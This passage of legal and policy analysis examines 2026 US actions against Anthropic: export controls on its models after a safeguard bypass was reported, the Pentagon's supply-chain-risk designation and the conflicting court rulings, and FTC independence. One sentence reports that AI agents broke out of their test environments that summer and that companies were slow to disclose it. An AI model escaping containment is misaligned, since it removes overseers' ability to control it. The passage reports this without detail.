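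On the text alone, Commerce's case looks strong for the weights, arguable for some answers and weak for ordinary access. A challenger might still have lost, because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), which involved a blacklisted textile company, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a challenger must therefore show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers. A judge could think Commerce had misread the law and still leave the order in place if the mistake was not plain. *Loper Bright*, which tells judges to read statutes for themselves, helps a challenger much less here than it would against most agencies.

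### The case for acting that night

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and hundreds of millions of people could use it. Within three days of the launch, a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success had reported to the government that the safeguards could be bypassed. On 12 June officials couldn't be sure how much of Fable's ability the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked a lot, attackers could find more flaws each day Fable stayed on the market and save them for later use, even after an order shut it down.

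Officials also asked Anthropic to pause, and sent the letter only after it declined. Congress had written the emerging-technology section because new inventions appear faster than Commerce can list them. Customers lost two models for less than three weeks and could keep using all of Anthropic's older ones. Waiting for a public rule might have done much more damage if the government was right. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass, quoted by Fortune (2026), defended the two weeks of work that led to the partial release as a way of keeping America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

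This is a good argument for a short halt while experts examined the bypass. It is less convincing for the next two weeks, when Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily and could show them that other models did the same thing. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. The argument also doesn't explain the secrecy. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control in a holding category of the export list, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. Commerce could have sent the letter on the first night and published the thresholds afterwards.

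The unequal treatment made many people suspect a grudge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic months earlier in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But if officials mainly wanted to hurt the company, it is odd that they lifted the order so soon, and odder that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month. Most of what happened would make sense if officials really feared hacking and acted faster because they already disliked Anthropic. Outsiders cannot rule out other explanations because officials have not published their reasons.

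### Who set the level, found the facts and acted

No law or published rule set an acceptable level of risk for Fable. The regulation refers to an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach foreign military intelligence but gives no number or baseline, and Lutnick decided that the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic defended the release on the basis of marginal risk, arguing that with its safeguards Fable was about as risky as models already on sale. Officials seem to have asked instead what an attacker could do to American systems that weren't ready. By that test GPT-5.5 should have worried them too, but they took no action against it.

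Amazon found the bypass and Anthropic measured it. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, denied that a phone call had prompted the order (S&P Global, 2026). A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing unit. Anthropic says that researchers from the same unit tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model like this one. But the public has heard the unit's view only through BIS and Anthropic, which each had a position to defend.

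Lutnick alone signed the order. Kessler testified that it did not go through interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Commerce could therefore cut off every foreign user by itself, while an application to restore one Canadian hospital's access would have gone to all four departments.

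Anthropic itself turned the models off for Americans because it saw no other way to comply with the order. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government used a list from Lutnick to decide who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had made that kind of decision itself in April, when it chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview.

### Congress asks questions

In their letter, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked which statutes Commerce relied on, who had done the technical tests, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first warned Anthropic, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. But four members can't compel a reply. Only a committee can issue a subpoena, and committee chairmen belong to the majority, which in 2026 was the president's party.

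The department said more at the July hearing, partly because BIS had asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

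A president can veto a resolution, but an agency can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated. Spending bills take months, though, and the order had ended before the hearing began, so oversight could only affect the next order. Lieu drew that lesson in an article supporting his own bill. He wrote that Washington had improvised, with no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

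### Why no court ruled

Legion LegalTech was well placed to sue. The American company, based in San Jose, uses Anthropic's models in the drafting and case-management tools it makes for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. Legion could also point to the signed order as evidence that the government caused its loss, which the social media users in *Murthy* had failed to prove.

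Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because ground lost to competitors during a suspension could not be won back. Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the 2018 act and that Fable's answers are informational materials, which IEEPA exempts.

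The court had almost no chance to rule before the controls ended. Its rules give the government seven days to oppose a request for a preliminary injunction. Even if Legion had requested one on the day it sued, the government's response would not have been due until 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls. Access returned on 1 July, and Legion dropped the suit.

A lawsuit against the order might have been able to continue under an exception to mootness, because Lutnick had kept open the option of a new order in writing. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. But a small company that has its product back gains very little from a judgment. A suit to set an order aside doesn't compensate the company for lost weeks,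 and it still has to pay its lawyers. The public had a strong interest in knowing whether the order was lawful, but nobody with the right to sue had a reason to keep paying for the case.

Anthropic had the most at stake but never sued over the order. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and it had confidentially filed to go public. Selling shares would have been difficult during a public dispute over whether the government could switch off its products. Negotiating also worked. When asked about Legion's suit, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

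The Fable order lasted five days less than the reissued eviction ban, which reached a Supreme Court ruling faster than any of the other emergency cases. An order that short will nearly always end before a court can rule on it, unless a judge grants a temporary restraining order. Judges can do that within days, but they are reluctant to when the government claims national security and the evidence is secret. If a case starts to go badly, officials can also withdraw the order and use the same legal theory to justify the next one.

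The order's effects can continue after its withdrawal. Commerce based the withdrawal on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. No statute requires these commitments, and Anthropic made them while its newest products were off the market. A court would find it hard to review promises that a company calls voluntary. Some of the commitments are probably good policy, and Anthropic had already been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years. It also asked for rules that apply equally to all developers.

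At the July hearing Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward under order 14409's voluntary framework. Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they skip that route. An untested power is useful for getting developers to come forward, because they have to plan for the chance that it is lawful. It would be less useful in a real emergency. If a developer refused to shut down a dangerous model, officials would have to go to court with a legal theory that no judge has accepted and that three of their own department's published opinions contradict.

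## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended before any judge could rule on it. However, two courts ruled on an older dispute between Anthropic and the government over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The courts took opposite sides.

Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, recounted the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its public terms, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited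 the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could pick a target and launch the strike.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

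The Pentagon objected that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and that a supplier adding its own limits gains a say over operations that nobody elected it to have. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that he would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A military commander would understandably find that intolerable. Anthropic answered that it was describing how its models fail, and it offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

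### The ultimatum

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

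The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The second would also have been hard to carry out. The act makes companies put the government's orders first, but the regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell a Claude without the two limits. The government could have answered that the limits were only contract terms and didn't change the product. Hegseth never used the act, so no court ruled on this.

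Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted soon afterwards that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a military aircraft maker's accounts department from using Claude.

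The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2011. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons, when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them.

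The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law and lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from the agency's information technology contracts and subcontracts. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

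Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March. Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive the written determination in the appeals court case until 19 March.

### Two temporary orders

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension.

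On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing only the section 4713 designation, refused to suspend it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them open, and decided on the balance of harms alone. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but noted that Amodei had said the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

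The judges probably overstated the harm to the government. They wrote that suspending the designation would force the military to prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier, but the Pentagon could have ended its own use of Claude without one. It had also told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The order is more convincing about subcontractors, since without the designation other companies could have kept using Claude in work for the Pentagon.

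The court sped up the case and heard argument on 19 May, but the exclusion had been in force for 206 days by the time it ruled. The order shows how much a temporary decision can depend on how judges describe the harm. When a company's loss is financial and the government is fighting a war, the company may lose at this stage even if it has the better legal argument.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that criticism.

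Lin's best evidence was the Pentagon's own justification, a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after the social media posts. He wrote that Anthropic's risk had increased partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

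One of Lin's arguments is weaker. The government's lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic even if the company had accepted the clause. But on 24 February Hegseth had offered not to exclude Anthropic if it accepted, and he would very likely have kept to that offer.

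Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. It had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. If asked, Anthropic could probably have resolved the main concern in the memo with one letter. The concern was that the company could switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Michael repeated the concern in a sworn statement on 17 March but had dropped it by his next one, a week later.

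Lin read "adversary" and "sabotage" in the statute as referring to covert attacks, and thought neither word described a supplier that argues openly over a contract. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

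Anthropic lost its claim, based on the steel seizure case *Youngstown*, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin ruled that Anthropic had cited the procurement statutes only in passing, and that under a 1994 Supreme Court decision a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She instead stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing. A president who gave the same instruction without the insults, after a proper hearing, would have a much better chance in court.

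Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair criticism of how she assessed the risk, but it does not explain why the Pentagon skipped steps that Congress had required.

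### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Fifteen outside briefs had supported Anthropic, from groups that included retired officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer's brief was the only one supporting the government.

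Katsas found "ample support" for the view that Claude might fail to do what the military needed, so he did not need to find that Anthropic might hack the Pentagon. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed recently over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

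The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but lets an agency delay it for an urgent national security reason.

Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. He disagreed about the cause, writing, "The nub of this dispute was contractual." Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which he went through the dates. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in 2025. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally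 refused the clause. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults were a poor guide to whether the action was lawful, and that Hegseth's post was mostly about the refusal anyway.

Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to address the First Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because that argument would have been a reason to join Katsas.

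Two commentators criticized the majority's reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with less certainty.

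There is a reasonable argument for reading section 4713 more narrowly than the majority did. In that section, "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and judges often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things similar to the rest of the list. The majority's reading lets the phrase cover a safety restriction that the supplier has openly described. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so an agency could make a similar argument about any of them. In the majority's favor, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when an existing law already said "an adversary", and judges usually assume that such a change in wording is meant to change the meaning.

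### How far judges should defer

As in the nuclear waste case, judges defer to officials' predictions, but since *Loper Bright* they have decided for themselves what a statute means. Judges therefore decide whether "manipulate" can include an openly declared restriction. They have more reason than usual to defer to officials in predicting whether Claude is likely to fail in an operation, because officials know about threats that courts don't.

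In April the D.C. Circuit cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, for the rule that judges do not lightly override such judgments. Lin cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that national security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role". Both precedents still stand, and the Supreme Court sided with the government in both. The D.C. Circuit and Lin differed on how much evidence they wanted before deferring to the government.

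Lin was willing to defer to a prediction that had some basis, but found no basis for the government's. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was distrust of the company. The majority in Washington saw the same opacity as a reason for caution. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

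That is true of every frontier model, so it can't by itself justify excluding one company. The majority needed a reason particular to Anthropic, and found it in the restrictions and the dispute over them. But Lin's ruling describes one of the refusals in detail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The version for national security users had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two contractual limits on the military.

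### Do the rulings conflict?

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's order, section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Temporary ruling | Blocked the actions on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No, the refused clause was the cause |
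| Fair procedure | Anthropic needed notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government, 2–1 |

The government can obey both rulings at once because the courts reviewed different actions under different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Other agencies may not carry out Trump's ban, and contractors may use Claude in their work for all other customers.

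The two courts contradict each other about why the government acted. From the same week in February and the same post by Hegseth, one found punishment for speech and the other found a failed negotiation. Part of the disagreement comes from the legal tests. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required it to prove only that speech was a substantial motive, then shifted the burden to the government. Lin's test is much harder for the government to meet when the evidence is mixed.

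Katsas seems right that Anthropic would have kept its contracts if it had accepted the clause, whatever it had said in public. Lin seems right that the refusal doesn't explain the government's other actions. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else, without telling thousands of unrelated companies to stop dealing with the supplier. Each court's explanation best fits the actions it was reviewing. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a buyer's decision about its own supply chain, where the government has wide freedom to choose. Lin was mostly reviewing orders that went far beyond that, and she treated them as uses of the government's power over the public, where it has less leeway.

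The courts also treated a leaked memo differently. In it, Amodei told his staff that much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying about their new deal was "just straight up lies". The D.C. Circuit's April order cited the memo to show how far relations had broken down. Lin gave it little weight because the article that revealed it was dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so Hegseth could not have relied on it. However, a court deciding whether to suspend an order may consider how things stand on the day it rules.

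### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse still listed it as open in mid-November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, though Henderson's dissent and the lack of earlier decisions on the statute make a rehearing more likely than usual.

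The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been before the Ninth Circuit since 2 April, and both sides asked the judges to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take up the dispute.

### What neither court decided

Both courts asked whether officials had statutory authority, gave honest reasons and followed the required steps. Neither ruled on whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are too dangerous a use of AI, and Lin ruled without saying that Anthropic's limits were wise or Katsas that the Pentagon needed to cross them. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to pick its own AI supplier. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could avoid its two limits by buying a model from a company that accepts the clause.

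For the military, "all lawful uses" leaves the risk tradeoff to existing law. That is a respectable position if Congress has considered the question, since a legislature has a better claim than a software company to set limits on an army. Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On weapons, the best-known American limit has been a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, that calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite that directive. Congress could put either of Anthropic's limits into a statute, and the "all lawful uses" clause that the company refused to sign would then include it.

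## Independent agencies after the Supreme Court's 2026 removal rulings

If Congress set a limit on AI by statute, someone would still have to apply it to each new model. For most of the past century, Congress gave jobs like that to independent agencies, whose heads the president could not fire over policy disagreements. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court removed that protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning applies to nearly every similar regulator. The Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

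### What removal protection did

Congress first used the design in 1887, for a commission that regulated the railways. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition, became the best-known example. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the 1914 law, a president could fire a commissioner only for a reason such as inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

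President Franklin Roosevelt ignored the legal limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when he fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who disliked much of what the agency did. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, because it filled in the details of statutes and heard cases. The president therefore did not need full control of it.

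Removal protection mostly delayed a new president's control of an agency. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so about three come open in four years, and a president had to wait most of a term for a majority unless commissioners left early. Presidents still had influence because they chose the FTC's chair and could use its budget as leverage, and its priorities shifted noticeably under each of the last four presidents. At the Federal Reserve, seven governors serve 14-year terms, so a one-term president normally fills only two seats.

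Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lists the subjects that Congress and past presidents wanted to keep at a distance from party politics, including nuclear energy, the money supply, workplace safety and chemical hazards. In each of them, relaxing a rule brings benefits quickly, while the harm may arrive under a later president. Alexander Hamilton saw the same problem in banking. The Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) quotes his 1790 argument that a national bank needed private directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

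### What economists have measured

The best evidence on agency independence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked 16 rich countries by how independent their central banks were, and compared average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year. Spain, New Zealand and Italy, near the bottom of the ranking, averaged more than 7%. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

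But a correlation across 16 countries can't show that independence caused low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and voters with such memories might insist on both an independent bank and stable prices. A 1992 study of up to 72 countries by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence predicted inflation only in the richer countries. In the poorer ones, how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better than legal independence did.

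Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, studied presidents' recorded contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's push for lower interest rates before the 1972 election to identify political pressure. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by more than 8% without helping the economy. This is stronger evidence about the United States than comparisons between countries, though it relies heavily on one president.

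John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity regulation in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. They scored each country on whether it had a regulatory law and whether its regulator was separate from the ministry, funded by licence fees and free from civil service pay scales. Countries with higher scores had more generating capacity per person, and the benefit kept growing for at least ten years. This fits Majone's argument that investors want promises that outlast an election.

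The temptation to take a benefit now and leave the harm to a successor is just as strong with frontier models, so that part of the evidence applies to AI, but the measurements mostly don't. A central bank has one main target, and statisticians publish the relevant data every month. A utility regulator can count power stations. An AI regulator would be trying to prevent rare disasters, and a decade without one could mean that it was wise, lucky or needlessly strict. Legislators would have to judge its independence mainly on the quality of its reasoning.

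### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statute's grounds for removal, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case, then ruled against her 6–3.

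Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. No one can do that alone, so Roberts concluded that the president must be able to remove the officials who do it for him. In 1789, when the first Congress debated who could dismiss department heads, James Madison's side persuaded the House to delete words that seemed to grant the president that power, because they believed he already had it. The Court endorsed that view in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about the postmaster of Portland, Oregon.

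The 1935 justices had also assumed that the FTC exercised no executive power. Today it enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, tries cases in-house and sues companies. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. He added that an agency outside the president's control is still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead, and cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters.

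Sotomayor answered that, apart from impeachment, the Constitution doesn't mention removal. In *The Federalist 77* Hamilton told voters that the Senate would have to agree before a president could displace an officer. (Roberts replied that Hamilton may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 he supported the president's power to remove officers.) In 1790 Congress put the chief justice and the vice president, whom a president can't fire from those offices, on a commission that managed the national debt. More than a dozen presidents later worked with Congress to build dozens of agencies, relying on the Court's 1935 ruling that Congress could limit the president's power to fire agency leaders.

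Roberts has the better argument about the old precedent, since the FTC plainly exercises executive power and Sotomayor barely disputes it. Sotomayor's best point comes at the end, where she writes that neither she nor the majority knows whether the change will make government more responsive or more oppressive, and that the Constitution leaves such guesses to elected politicians. The evidence from economics supports her that far, since it gives some reason to protect some regulators but no reason to think that one rule suits all of them.

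Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies broad power to make rules and judge disputes because it thought the president would not control them, and now he does. Congress can delegate power by a simple majority but will struggle to take it back, because a president will veto the bill. Gorsuch therefore wants the Court to strike down vague delegations and apply the major questions doctrine more firmly. If a majority of the Court agrees, a statute that simply told a commission to prevent "unacceptable" AI risks would be at risk of being struck down.

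### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an accusation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The president can remove governors only "for cause". A trial judge ordered that Cook stay in office during her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court refused 5–4 to suspend that order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that judges can review the president's reason, that the reason must meet a "substantial threshold", and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether Trump may eventually remove her.

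Roberts wrote this opinion too. He and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors from removal, but Justice Clarence Thomas disputed it in his dissent, so Roberts addressed the question. He reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Both influenced the currency, and presidents did not control them.

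Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought a few paragraphs on that history were far too little, given the "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. She seems right about the tension. If the danger is that politicians will trade long-term stability for short-term popularity, it applies to nuclear safety as well as interest rates. The history is a real difference, but only one of age. Kavanaugh was also open about the economic consideration, warning that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies", as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

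### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The president can now fire any FTC commissioner, and AI companies are among the first to be affected. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the agency's investigation of the two companies on 30 September, a day after they signed the White House accord. On 14 October the FTC sent each of them a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. According to an anonymous source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The source also said that the FTC planned to question outside AI organisations and make top executives testify. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

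The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Under a test Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test fits a catastrophe poorly, because the harm might fall on people who never used the product. But it gives the FTC more direction from Congress on how to weigh risks than Commerce had when it acted against Fable 5.

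The inquiry may have an innocent explanation. AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer, companies had been slow to disclose it, and the consumer protection agency asked for the documents. The two companies that received the first demands have very different relations with the administration, which makes a simple grudge less likely. Voters who think the inquiry is too harsh or too soft know that the president is responsible for it.

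The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord. He can therefore ask a company for voluntary commitments and also investigate it, and he serves at the pleasure of a president who spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. In 2024, two or three commissioners from the other party could have read the documents and objected in public, but by June 2026 the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

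None of the public evidence settles which reading is right. That uncertainty is a drawback of the change, because removal protection gave outsiders some reason to believe that an investigation was about its stated subject. The courts remain a check. A company can refuse a demand, and the FTC must then ask a judge to enforce it. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, as probable retaliation for its speech, and the government appealed. Paul, Weiss expects some companies to go further and argue that an agency loses its powers along with its independence. The argument looks weak, because the Court has usually struck down the removal clause and left the rest of the statute alone.

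### Whom a regulator should answer to

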